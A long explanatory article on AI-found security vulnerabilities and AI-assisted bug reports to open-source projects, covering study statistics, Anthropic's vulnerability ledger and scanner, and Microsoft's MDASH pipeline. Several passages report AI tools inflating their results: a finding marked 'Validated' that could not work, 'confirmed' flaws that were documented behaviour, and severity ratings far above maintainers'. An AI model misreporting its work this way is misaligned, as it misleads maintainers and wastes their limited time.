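Among reports with a verdict, maintainers had also confirmed a larger share of the AI-involved ones (61%) than of the others (51%). This may be because of where the reports were sent, since projects differ in how many of their reports are valid. Suppose one project confirms 80% of its reports and another 40%, regardless of who writes them. AI-involved reports would then be confirmed more often than others if more of them went to the first project. This could easily have happened here, because Python projects received 48% of the AI-involved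 reports but only 24% of all reports.

The researchers therefore compared AI-involved reports with others from the same project and quarter, then averaged the differences, giving more weight to projects and quarters with more AI-involved reports. The lead in completeness shrank to 8.7 percentage points but remained statistically significant. In validity, AI-involved reports went from ten points ahead to 0.4 points behind, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

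| Role of AI | Reports | Valid | Invalid | Undecided | Valid among decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered | 396 | 26% | 12% | 62% | 68% |
| AI-assisted | 2,508 | 32% | 21% | 47% | 61% |
| Suspected | 96 | 23% | 36% | 41% | 39% |
| Other | 117,918 | 29% | 28% | 43% | 51% |

*These percentages are before the adjustment for project and quarter.*

A complete report can still be invalid, because the measure only covers whether a report contains concrete details, and those details may be false. The report of an invented HTTP/3 attack on curl, for example, would have scored well.

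Completeness was still associated with validity. Among all decided reports, maintainers confirmed 60% of those with high completeness, 49% of those with medium completeness and 38% of those with low completeness. At those rates, the extra completeness of AI-involved reports should have raised their validity rate by only about 1.5 percentage points, which was too small a gain for the study to detect reliably. For AI-assisted reports, which made up most of the AI-involved group, the plausible range for the difference in validity ran from 3 points lower to 5 points higher.

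### AI-discovered reports that nobody judged

The AI-discovered reports were the most complete, but the share that maintainers confirmed as valid was 10.9 percentage points lower than for other reports, after adjustment. The percentages in the table imply that maintainers had confirmed 101 of them, rejected 48 and left 247 undecided. The true share of valid reports could be anywhere from 26% to 88%, depending on how many of the undecided ones are valid. The lower rate was not due to more rejections, and among reports with a verdict, the difference from other reports was not significant.

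Fewer than one in five of these reports received a reply from a maintainer within 30 days. Of 160 that were closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict, and 71 of those had no comments. Liu and colleagues suggest that maintainers have little reason to investigate a theoretical flaw that hasn't affected any users, especially if no person is available to answer questions. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) describes a discussion among fifteen maintainers at the EuroPython conference that kept returning to the loss of human connection, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it.

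AI-assisted reports, however, took more work than comparable reports. Maintainers performed an average of 0.46 more actions on each within 30 days, such as testing the bug or examining the code. Reports without known AI involvement averaged two actions. Maintainers also asked for more information about AI-assisted reports, even though these were more complete when filed. The researchers think maintainers had to separate what the reporter had seen from AI-generated guesses.

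Among AI-involved reports with a verdict, the valid share rose by 4.9 percentage points a quarter, or nearly 20 a year. Better models are a likely cause. However, the undecided share of AI-involved reports also grew, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in the first nine months of 2026. If maintainers judge convincing reports first and leave the doubtful ones, the valid share will be higher among decided reports than among all reports. Maintainers had also had the least time to judge the newest reports, though the trend held when the researchers left out the last quarter. The researchers estimated the trend only for AI-involved reports, so it is unclear whether other reports improved too.

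### A "validated" attack and a backwards check

When maintainers rejected an AI-involved report, they were somewhat more likely than usual to say that it made incorrect technical claims or that they couldn't reproduce the problem. Incorrect claims were especially common in rejected AI-discovered reports, appearing 14 percentage points more often than in other rejected reports.

In January 2026, one of these went to Browser-use, a project that lets AI agents operate a web browser. An automated security tool running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced ten findings "after 23.1% false positive reduction via multi-agent review", presumably meaning it had discarded three of thirteen. One finding described an attack, marked "Validated", that would work if the attacker could control a certain web address. That address was fixed in the project's own code, so an attacker could not change it. Someone from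 the project replied that the findings were not accurate.

In March a person using Claude reported a mistake to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. According to a comment in the code, a function should return an error if either of two inputs was missing, but the code carried on if either was present. The reporter admitted they were not an expert on the processor design involved, and only described how the code differed from the comment. A maintainer confirmed the bug and promised a fix and new tests.

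The researchers picked these two cases as illustrations, so they don't show that modest reports are usually right. But the word "Validated" was of no use to Browser-use's maintainers, much like the "confirmed" label on Mythos's findings in curl.

### Which uses of AI went with valid reports

Liu and colleagues analysed all 68,773 reports with a verdict, with or without AI, to see what valid reports had in common. They give the results as odds ratios. If *p* is the probability that a report is valid, its odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), so a report with a 60% chance of being valid has odds of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. An odds ratio is the odds for reports with a given feature divided by the odds for otherwise similar reports without it, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

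AI help with reproducing the bug had an odds ratio of 2.25 for a report being valid. This would raise odds of 1.5 to about 3.4, and the probability from 60% to 77%. The report would therefore be about 1.3 times as likely to be valid, not 2.25 times.

| What AI helped with | Share of AI-assisted reports | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Chance of being valid, if otherwise 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
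| Reproducing or testing the bug | 13% | 2.25 (1.16–4.38) | 77% |
| Diagnosing the problem | 56% | 1.42 (1.07–1.87) | 68% |
| Suggesting a fix | 42% | 1.36 (1.02–1.82) | 67% |
| Writing the report | 33% | 1.05 (0.78–1.41) | 61% |
| Looking up information | 10% | 0.93 (0.72–1.20) | 58% |
| Supporting debugging | 9% | 0.66 (0.39–1.12) | 50% |

*The shares cover the 2,084 AI-assisted reports that revealed what the AI had done. One report can involve several tasks.*

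Only the first two results were significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The result for suggesting a fix narrowly missed significance, and its odds ratio is so close to the one for diagnosis that the difference between them means little. Help with writing had no detectable effect.

Using AI to reproduce the bug had the strongest association with a report's validity, but few reporters did it. This does not prove that asking a model for a reproducer makes a report better, because real bugs are easier to reproduce than imaginary ones and careful reporters may be more likely to try. Maintainers still benefit if a failed attempt persuades someone not to send the report.

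### When the reproducer is wrong

A model can also write a reproducer that doesn't work. Maintainers rejected eight of the 34 reproducers that reporters had explicitly described as AI-generated (23.5%), compared with 5.1% of others. With only 34 cases, the first rate is very uncertain, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

The researchers compared these reproducers with others from the same quarter but not necessarily the same project, so stricter projects may account for some of the gap. Maintainers may also examine anything labelled as AI-generated more closely. They used 13 of the 34 reproducers, a slightly higher proportion than for other reproducers, but the numbers are again small.

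Both AI-generated and other explanations did worse than AI-generated reproducers. Maintainers rejected 59% of the technical claims that reporters attributed to AI and 55% of other technical claims. Even in reports they confirmed as valid, they rejected or corrected about a third of the technical claims and a third of the proposed fixes. Maintainers therefore still have to check the explanation and the patch after confirming that a bug is real.

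### Fifty-three reports of their own

Liu and colleagues also followed their own advice when they submitted 53 reports of AI-discovered bugs. Each report named the affected version and component and included the smallest input that triggered the bug, the commands to run and a record of the crash. The submitters reran every test on the latest version of the software. Other team members then checked whether the test had used the software incorrectly, which can crash even sound software. The reports disclosed the use of AI, and a named submitter remained responsible for follow-up, including answering questions.

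Maintainers accepted 37 of the 53 reports (69.8%), rejected two and had not decided on the remaining 14. Of the 39 reports with a verdict, they accepted 94.9%. The overall acceptance rate would stay at 69.8% if they rejected all 14 undecided reports and rise to 96% if they accepted them all. One of the rejected reports described a weakness that maintainers did not think worth fixing. The other described failures that occurred only when special error-detection tools were switched on.

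The researchers compare their 69.8% with the 25.5% for AI-discovered reports in the main study, but this exaggerates the benefit of their advice. They found their bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures, so every finding began with an actual failure. In the main study, only 4% of the AI-discovered reports came from fuzzing, while about half came from reading code.

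A fairer baseline for the team's 95% is the 73% of decided fuzzing reports that maintainers confirmed in the main study. The team still did clearly better, but several of the researchers had built AI fuzzing tools before, and a less experienced reporter might not do as well. The experiment also had no comparison group of reports sent without the extra checks. Acceptance meant only that the bug was real, so the experiment does not show how many of the 37 a security team would have called vulnerabilities.

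### The Linux Foundation's survey

Maintainers give a more negative account of AI contributions. In October 2026, the Linux Foundation's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* put low-quality "AI slop" at one in four incoming pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). In projects with more than 50 contributors, the figure was 31%.

These figures are estimates. Rudra (2026) points out in *Red Hat Funded a Report* that the 25% comes from only 111 respondents. The full survey had 234, including both contributors and maintainers. The Linux Foundation and partners such as Red Hat, which sponsored the report, recruited them through newsletters, social media and other channels. The Linux Foundation's invitation, *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development*, was open to both people who used AI and people who didn't, and included a discount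 on training courses for 15 to 20 minutes of their time. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more willing to answer.

The survey asked how AI had affected the number of contributions, the time people spent writing and reviewing code, project rules and trust. Of the maintainers, 59% had seen contributions increase. Among those in large projects, 69% had seen an increase and 64% said that reviews took longer. In *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, Carter describes submissions that look clean to reviewers at first but lack proper testing or don't fit the software's design.

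Burnout and the quality of contributions were both common concerns among the maintainers of large projects who replied, at 63% and 60%. The gap is too small to mean much, although the ranking of burnout first got a lot of attention. Even if all 234 respondents had answered and had been a random sample, each percentage would have had a margin of error of about six points.

### Why the survey and the study differ

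Liu and colleagues found far fewer false reports that visibly involved AI. In the third quarter of 2026, 8.3% of bug reports visibly involved AI. If maintainers rejected a fifth of those, as they did over the whole period, fewer than 2% of that quarter's bug reports were both visibly AI-involved and wrong.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each group was judging. The survey was about code, and a coding agent can produce a pull request for someone who has never run into a bug. A working change can also be slop, for instance if it is needlessly complicated or nobody wants it. The bug-report study measured only whether maintainers had confirmed the problem, so an accurate but tedious report about a trivial bug would count as valid, even though a tired maintainer might well call it slop.

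Six in ten of the survey's contributors also said they read AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). People who send unchecked code in bulk are unlikely to spend twenty minutes on a Linux Foundation survey, so the maintainers were probably complaining about contributors who didn't answer it.

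Undisclosed AI use may explain some of the rest. About one in five contributors in the survey never mention that they used AI. Three in four maintainers said they use AI tools to help vet contributions, yet Liu and colleagues could identify AI in only 3.4% of maintainers' replies to bug reports in 2026. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts people and the other counts replies, but such a large gap suggests that a lot of AI use leaves no public trace. If many of the "other" bug reports also involved AI, the study would tend to understate any difference in validity between reports written with and without AI.

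## Anthropic's public record of AI-found vulnerabilities

Liu and colleagues had to infer from public trackers which bug reports involved AI, and they could not see unreported findings. Anthropic publishes fuller counts of the flaws its own models find in open-source software, including those it has not yet reported. In November 2026, it said that 94.2% of checked findings were real. That month, curl accepted 11% of the findings it received from Anthropic's scanner as vulnerabilities. Both figures can be right because they measure different things.

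### Project Glasswing and its ledger

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, gives selected organisations early access to the Mythos model so that they can fix flaws before attackers have a comparable one. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, most of the roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds of High or Critical flaws in their own software within a month. One partner, the network company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs and considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can't measure these results because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix their own products quietly.

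In a separate effort, Anthropic scans open-source projects itself and keeps a public record of its findings. It publishes running totals on a dashboard, along with a ledger that has an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report (Anthropic, 2026). At first, an entry shows only a date and a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. Anthropic reveals the details once the period of secrecy is over. Anyone can then recompute the hash to check that the company has not rewritten them, because any change would produce a different hash.

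The public record partly addresses the security expert Bruce Schneier's complaint in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. But a hash can't show that a finding is correct. It also doesn't prove when Anthropic made the finding, because the date beside it comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared.

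### From candidate to fix

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that one of its Claude models produces. Each candidate then waits for one of six outside security firms, which reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real and rates its severity. If the problem is real, the firm writes a report for the project's maintainers, who decide whether and how to fix it.

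Anthropic also sends some findings straight to maintainers without this review, often at their request. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 findings reported (63%) had been sent this way. Most of the company's reports therefore no longer fit the description in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which says that each report "generally reflects a finding that a human security researcher has reviewed and confirmed".

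The percentages in this debate have different denominators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the number of ledger entries marked fixed, and the other counts come from the dashboard.

| Count on 2 November 2026 | Number | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates that outside firms reviewed | 6,376 | 37,966 candidates | 17% |
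| Reviewed candidates that the firms judged valid | 6,009 | 6,376 reviewed | 94.2% |
| Findings reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 37,966 candidates | 13% |
| Reports that maintainers answered | 3,635 | 5,087 reported | 71% |
| Reported findings patched, on the dashboard | 629 | 5,087 reported | 12% |
| Entries in the ledger | 7,349 | 37,966 candidates | 19% |
| Entries marked fixed, in the ledger | 217 | 7,349 entries | 3% |

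Only 1,862 findings had reached maintainers after a firm's review, fewer than a third of the number judged valid. Some of the others were duplicates, but Anthropic says many are confirmed bugs it has not had the capacity to report.

### Which candidates the firms reviewed

The 94.2% covers only about a sixth of the candidates, and they are not a random sample. Anthropic says it prioritizes High and Critical findings but does not publish a more exact rule. The figures for May suggest that the preference was strong. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that firms had reviewed 1,900 candidates by then. Mythos had rated about nine in ten of these High or Critical, compared with 27% of all 23,019 candidates.

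It is hard to estimate how many of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates are valid. Subtracting the High and Critical findings from the May totals leaves about 150 less severe ones, and the firms judged roughly 94% of those valid. The sample is small, and the firms may have received the most promising cases, but it gives no sign that the less severe findings were more often wrong.

The share judged valid has also risen, from 90.8% in May to 91.4% in August and 94.2% in November. Better findings cannot fully explain the last increase. By 26 August the firms had reviewed 5,008 candidates, of which 4,576 were judged valid and 432 had failed. By November they had reviewed 1,368 more, but the total number of failures had fallen to 367. Either reviewers reversed some earlier verdicts or Anthropic removed some failed candidates from the count. The company does not mention this in its notes on the November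 update.

### A real bug or a vulnerability

The security firms decide whether the model has found a real bug, and the maintainers then judge that bug against their project's threat model. Anthropic's "true positive rate" therefore includes bugs that somebody had already reported, and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix because they fall outside the threat model or affect code that an attacker can't normally reach. Anthropic says it has to rely on the firms because it learns what the maintainers think only after they have received a report, and it describes the rate as just one proxy for impact.

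Curl judged that 91% of its 45 scanner findings described real problems, which is close to Anthropic's figure, but that only 11% were vulnerabilities. The encryption library wolfSSL had similar results. *OSS Scanner* by Cornelißen (2026) quotes wolfSSL co-founder Todd Ouska as saying that all but two of the 74 reports it received were valid and that five became CVEs. That makes 97% valid and 7% CVEs, although the CVE figure may understate the number of vulnerabilities because projects sometimes fix one without publishing a CVE.

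The 11% should not be applied to the 6,009 findings that the firms confirmed. The scanner had rated nearly all of curl's findings Low, but the firms mostly reviewed High and Critical ones, which are more likely to meet a project's definition of a vulnerability.

Severity ratings show a similar gap between reviewers and maintainers. The dashboard compares Claude's ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings, and they match exactly for 88%. Claude rated 77% of these findings High or Critical, and the firms 76%. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026), a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, reports that among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% High or Critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic says that maintainers often have severity rules that Claude does not see when it rates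 a finding.

Even the agreement with the firms is probably overstated, because the comparison includes only findings in the ledger. Anthropic reports the most serious findings first, so a finding that a firm has downgraded is less likely to be there. In the May figures, which were not limited to the ledger, 69% of the valid findings that Mythos had rated High or Critical kept one of those ratings after review, compared with 96% in the November comparison.

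### VulnCheck's criticisms

VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and how attackers use them, so it benefits if customers doubt that an AI company's totals reliably show which flaws matter. But it has followed the ledger more closely than almost anyone. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published on 9 November, Garrity called it "a staggering failure" that the number of ledger entries marked fixed had risen by only 15 in two months, to 217, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates.

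The ledger seems to undercount fixes. Over roughly the same period, the dashboard's count of patched findings rose from 421 to 629. Garrity noticed in September that the two counts did not match. A likely reason is that the ledger lists a finding as fixed only after Anthropic has revealed its details, which may be weeks after the patch. Garrity could match the fixed entries in September to 113 named projects, and Anthropic does not name a project until it reveals the finding.

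Still, 629 patches is not many, and Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure of impact than the true positive rate, although they take time to appear. In May it gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still within the usual 90 days before publication. Some projects had fixed flaws without an advisory, so Anthropic might have missed those fixes. It also conceded that it was adding work to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

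VulnCheck also counted more than 1,650 duplicates in November, up from two in September. In the ledger, a duplicate is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another Anthropic finding. If the bug was already known, Anthropic withdraws the entry. Garrity instead took the increase to mean that other people had found the flaws while Anthropic's findings were waiting for review. His concern about delay is still reasonable, since in September he had found 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them.

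The duplicates probably also wasted maintainers' time. Anthropic says it had reported many of them before discovering they were duplicates, and it lowered its totals in November. According to Cornelißen, Anthropic said in October that it had sent almost 5,000 unreviewed reports at maintainers' request. The November dashboard shows only 3,225 direct reports. If duplicates account for most of the difference, about a third of the unreviewed reports described the same bug as another of Anthropic's findings.

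The 419 withdrawn findings are a poor measure of how often the models were wrong. Anthropic withdraws an entry if it retracts the finding, if it learns that the bug was already known, or if an edit to the details gives the finding a new hash.

Garrity also argues that the danger has been exaggerated, because attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs he credits to Anthropic. That is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, since private reporting is meant to get them fixed before attackers can exploit them.

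### The OSS Scanner

Garrity's complaint that Anthropic is shifting validation work to maintainers is harder to answer, because projects that join Anthropic's free OSS Scanner service receive reports straight from the models. Anthropic launched the service on 8 October 2026 because its reviewers could not keep up. In six months its models had produced over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

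Joining is voluntary. A core maintainer applies through the service's public repository and supplies a contact address and instructions for building the software. Anthropic accepts established projects that matter to infrastructure and users' security. It then emails the maintainers a bundle of reports. Each report includes an explanation, a reproducer and, where possible, a proposed patch and the code change that introduced the flaw. Later scans look for new flaws and old ones that earlier scans missed.

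AI agents check the findings before Anthropic sends them, but no person does. The main published evidence of the findings' quality is a test of an early version of the scanning service, which Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*. Professional testers examined 97 High and Critical findings from 48 projects. They judged 85 good enough for Anthropic's normal disclosure process and one invalid. The other 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings.

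Cornelißen objects that the testers normally check findings for Anthropic, and that they saw no Medium or Low findings, which cause much of the routine triage work. Curl's findings were all Medium or Low, and they mainly support another of his objections, that a real bug may still be misclassified.

Anthropic accepts that the scanner can overstate severity or misunderstand what a project is meant to protect against. Maintainers can give it instructions about what to test, which inputs might come from an attacker and how to rate severity. These instructions may not need to be long. In *not a security issue*, Nesbitt (2026) recommends a list of patterns that do not count as vulnerabilities, with enough reasoning for a person or a tool to recognise similar cases. He thinks curl relied mainly on such a list when it sorted through its Mythos findings in May.

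Under the scanner's terms, maintainers are responsible for checking every report and patch before they act on it. The terms include a warning that a report may describe something that is not a vulnerability, and that a patch may be incomplete or break the software. Anthropic sets no deadline for unreviewed findings, but if it later confirms one itself, a 90-day period before publication may begin. Maintainers therefore don't have to rush to check doubtful reports, but, as Cornelißen notes, there is also no date by which anyone must look at a real flaw buried in a long list. By contrast, for flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, its general policy shortens the standard period from 90 days to 30 for High and Critical flaws and 45 for the rest.

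Some maintainers are happy to check the reports. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that Anthropic's reports, including the unreviewed ones, were as good as those from people and sometimes better, particularly when they came with a working exploit.

According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page, the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws. Cornelißen complains that this helps the projects that need it least, while a library that two people maintain in their evenings still has to wait for Anthropic's reviewers. But those two people would probably be worse off receiving 45 unreviewed reports, unless one described a flaw as serious as the one Tong found in curl.

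## Systems that test a finding before anyone is told

Anthropic's scanner sends maintainers reports that no person has checked. In a pilot that GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, described in November 2026, their researchers instead checked the findings by hand and told maintainers only about the ones they could confirm.

### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

A pilot by Microsoft and GitHub turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports to six open-source projects, according to Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026). The Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 describes the steps in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). A Microsoft model called MAI Cyber did the first scan, and GitHub Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab then tested the remaining findings by hand and worked out a fix for each real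 problem before writing to the maintainers.

"Thousands" means at least 2,000, so at most about 5% of findings became reports. The model's precision may have been much higher, because some discarded findings were duplicates of real ones.

The six projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. By 15 November their maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported problems, and 14 of those fixes had reached users in a release. At least 56% of the reports therefore described something worth fixing. The other 44 could include rejected reports as well as ones that nobody had got to yet. Some of the 55 may have been ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities, since maintainers fix both.

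The researchers spent an average of about two days per project on manual checks, or twelve days for all six. That is about an hour per report if one person did the work, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers worked on it full time. Both figures are roughly within the one to eight hours that Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate a maintainer needs to check a report. The pilot therefore probably didn't save much time per report, but paid staff did the checking instead of the projects' maintainers.

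An ImageMagick maintainer told the organisers that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, and that validated reports with a suggested fix made the work much faster. A Netty maintainer said that fixing flaws is now the hard part, because it depends on the maintainers' limited time.

All six projects receive money from GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, so they already had a relationship with the people reporting the flaws. This gave the pilot the existing trust that Valsorda considers necessary for an outsider to help with triage. A stranger who sent equally good reports might have waited longer for an answer. Microsoft also had a commercial interest, as it announced its next security model, MAI Cyber 2, at the same time.

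GitHub Security Lab has a researcher check every report from its own AI audits, according to Zorz's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026).

### A competition that penalised wrong answers

The pilot shares its codename with MDASH, Microsoft's system for finding and testing vulnerabilities. Several of MDASH's developers came from Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year, $29.5 million competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Competing teams built systems that found and fixed flaws in open-source software without human help. The scoring required a working demonstration of each flaw and penalised inaccurate submissions.

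These rules reverse the incentives of a typical bug bounty, where guesses that take little effort can be profitable. In the competition, guesses without a demonstration would have earned nothing and lowered the team's score, so teams had reason to test a finding before submitting it, even when testing was expensive. Team Atlanta used more than 100 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, on one OpenAI model alone.

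Outside a competition, the penalty has almost no equivalent. HackerOne's reputation points come closest, but they barely penalize a reporter who presents ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. Microsoft's engineers have a stronger reason to be careful. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* explains that each finding in the company's products goes to a particular owner who has to deal with it, so a tool that raises false alarms creates work for colleagues.

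### How MDASH discards findings

MDASH uses more than 100 AI agents, which are language models with their own instructions and tools, in five stages.

Microsoft's system first indexes the code and works out where an attacker's data could enter, partly from the code's change history. This keeps the later stages from spending time on code outside the review. After the first version, Microsoft improved how the system separates the code under review from the surrounding code.

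Most of the scanning agents then look for one type of flaw each, and Microsoft designed them by studying past CVEs and their fixes. Taesoo Kim, who leads FORGE Lab, says in Microsoft's *From research to reality* that a model told to look for everything gets distracted. A general-purpose agent still finds more than half of the bugs, though these tend to be shallow. Each agent should report as much as it can at this stage, because later stages can remove false alarms but can't recover missed flaws.

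In the validation stage, other agents debate whether an attacker could reach the suspected flaw and gain anything from it. One agent plays a developer who insists that the behaviour is intended. Kim added this role because developers often respond to a report by pointing to the documentation, even when the program has crashed. Another argues the attacker's side. If they can't agree, they vote, and the system marks the disputed finding as less certain so that later stages examine it more closely. Microsoft uses several different models, which should help because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

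This debate can filter out reports that misread the code, describe flaws no attacker could reach, or mistake documented behaviour for a vulnerability. Three of Mythos's five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl were documented behaviour. But the agents rely on what the project has written down, and they have to guess if the maintainers have never explained which attackers they defend against.

Next, MDASH groups findings that have the same underlying cause, such as those that a single patch would fix. In the final stage, an agent tries to prove the flaw exists by constructing an input that should trigger it and running the program on that input, in some cases with a tool that detects memory errors. If nothing happens, the argument for the flaw may have been plausible but wrong. MDASH does this only for types of flaw that can be tested this way.

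### A perfect score on 21 planted flaws

Microsoft tested MDASH on StorageDrive, a sample device driver it uses when interviewing security researchers. The driver contains 21 planted flaws. In one run with default settings, MDASH found all 21 and raised no false alarms. Microsoft has never published the driver, so it is very unlikely to be in the models' training data.

This is a good result, but it is weak evidence about precision on real projects. Suppose the driver also has 300 sound functions, and a tool wrongly flags 1% of sound functions on average. If its errors are independent, its chance of getting through the whole driver without a false alarm is:

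(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 5%

A perfect score on a driver of that size could therefore only just rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%. In the earlier example of a program with 10 flawed functions out of 10,000, a 1% rate made more than nine in ten findings wrong. A test needs much more flaw-free code to show that a tool is precise when flaws are rare.

The planted flaws may also be easier to recognise than natural ones, since Microsoft put them there for job candidates to find. Nobody has to decide whether a planted flaw counts as a vulnerability, a question curl's maintainers spend much of their time on.

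Microsoft also ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components. The system rediscovered 27 of 28 known flaws in one and all seven in the other. These detection rates don't measure how many false alarms came with the correct findings, and Microsoft warns that they don't predict how many future flaws the system will find.

### Results on real projects

FORGE Lab has also used MDASH on the Linux kernel. Its researchers sent the kernel's developers 59 bug reports, which led to 38 merged fixes and 33 CVEs, according to Zhang's *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (2026). The number of CVEs is more informative than the number of fixes, because the developers would have fixed many ordinary bugs too. But people decided which findings to send, so the results reflect their judgement as well as the system's accuracy.

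The security firm Trail of Bits runs a larger effort, Patch the Planet, in which its engineers use OpenAI's coding agent Codex alongside fuzzing and other established techniques. According to the firm's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), finding bugs is now the easy part, and it takes more work to confirm them, rate their severity and write a patch that the maintainer will accept.

| Effort | Reports | Fixed | Share fixed |
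|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot, six projects | 99 | 55 | 56% |
| FORGE Lab, Linux kernel | 59 | 38 | 64% |
| Patch the Planet, 70 codebases | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |

Maintainers may have had less time to deal with Patch the Planet's reports, and the projects differ, so its lower share does not mean that its reports are worse.

The dashboard for Patch the Planet divides its 2,036 "potential bugs reported" into three categories. "Merged upstream" (466) means that the project has accepted a fix, "fix open upstream" (213) means that somebody has proposed one, and the other 1,357 are "reported + confirmed". Trail of Bits says the total includes reports closed during triage. Because the three categories add up to that total, the closed reports must be in one of them, most likely "reported + confirmed". That label therefore may not mean that maintainers agreed the bugs were real, and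 nobody can calculate a confirmation rate from these figures.

The total may also include duplicates. The entries for Scapy, a tool for working with network traffic, include pairs with almost the same title. Two of them describe a similar run of database packets that makes Scapy stop reading traffic, but one is rated High severity and the other Medium. Entries with similar titles can have different causes, so these pairs are only a reason to be cautious with the count.

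A potential bug may not be a vulnerability. Trail of Bits sent curl 22 items in June, and curl accepted only one as a vulnerability.

### What a working demonstration proves

Kim gives the example of a program that displays PDF files. A tool that only reads the code may flag something suspicious without establishing whether an attacker can reach it or create the conditions that make it fail. If an agent produces a PDF that crashes the program, that file shows that an attacker can do both.

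But a crash doesn't show how much harm an attacker could do. Kim says there is a huge difference between crashing a program and taking control of it, and his lab is now trying to automate the step from a crash to control. In the kernel work, the researchers showed in eight cases that a local user could gain full control of the system, though they may not have tried this for every flaw they reported.

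The harm also has to matter under the project's threat model, and running the code can't show whether it does. All 45 findings that curl received from Anthropic's scanner came with a reproducer, so a system that rejects only what it can't demonstrate would have passed nearly all of them, including the 40 that curl did not accept as vulnerabilities.

The test setup can be wrong as well. In some benchmark tasks, MDASH crashed its own copy of a program, but the same input failed in the official test. Sometimes the two copies had different build settings, and sometimes MDASH had tested the wrong part of the software. A maintainer given such a report would find that the reproducer didn't work, even though the reporter had seen a crash. This may be one reason maintainers in Liu and colleagues' study rejected nearly a quarter of the reproducers that reporters had labelled as AI-generated.

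An input can crash the program because of a different bug from the one in the report. The demonstration then works, but the explanation and proposed patch are wrong. Running the input again after applying the patch can catch some of these mistakes, and Kim wants to use working attacks to test patches automatically. A patch is inadequate if the attack still succeeds. Even if the patch stops that attack, it may not stop others that use the same flaw.

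A demonstration can't show that a finding is new, because it works just as well on a flaw that someone else has already reported. MDASH can remove duplicates among its own findings, but that would not have stopped several people from reporting the same bug to the kernel team.

### Real flaws that fail the test

Requiring proof also discards some real flaws. The best figures on this come from CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 projects. A system receives the vulnerable code and a general description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. MDASH scored 88.45% when Microsoft introduced it and later 96.5%, though the later score also counts crashes from flaws other than the intended one.

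Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* examines the 52 tasks that the later version failed:

| Stage that failed | Tasks | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | 8 | MDASH did not find the flaw |
| Validation | 10 | It found the flaw but rejected it as a false alarm |
| Proof | 34 | It could not produce a working demonstration |

In 44 of the 52 failures (85%), MDASH found the right flaw but then rejected it or failed to prove it. If it reported only what it could demonstrate, maintainers would never hear about these flaws.

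Most of the reasons were unrelated to whether the flaw was dangerous. Some programs accept only complicated files, such as fonts or video, and MDASH couldn't construct one valid enough to reach the faulty code. Other programs took too long to build. An attacker with more time, or with a working copy of the program already installed, might not have either problem.

One of the ten validation failures involved a use-after-free, the same kind of memory error as curl's High-severity flaw from September. The scanning agent had described it only as a risk "if any destructor or cleanup code attempts to free" the memory. The agents in the debate could not find a way for this to happen, so they rejected the finding. When Microsoft repeated the scan with newer models, GPT-5.5 identified the exact line that freed the memory. The first agent was right to word its finding cautiously because it had not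 traced the whole path, but the system dismissed a real flaw because that detail was missing.

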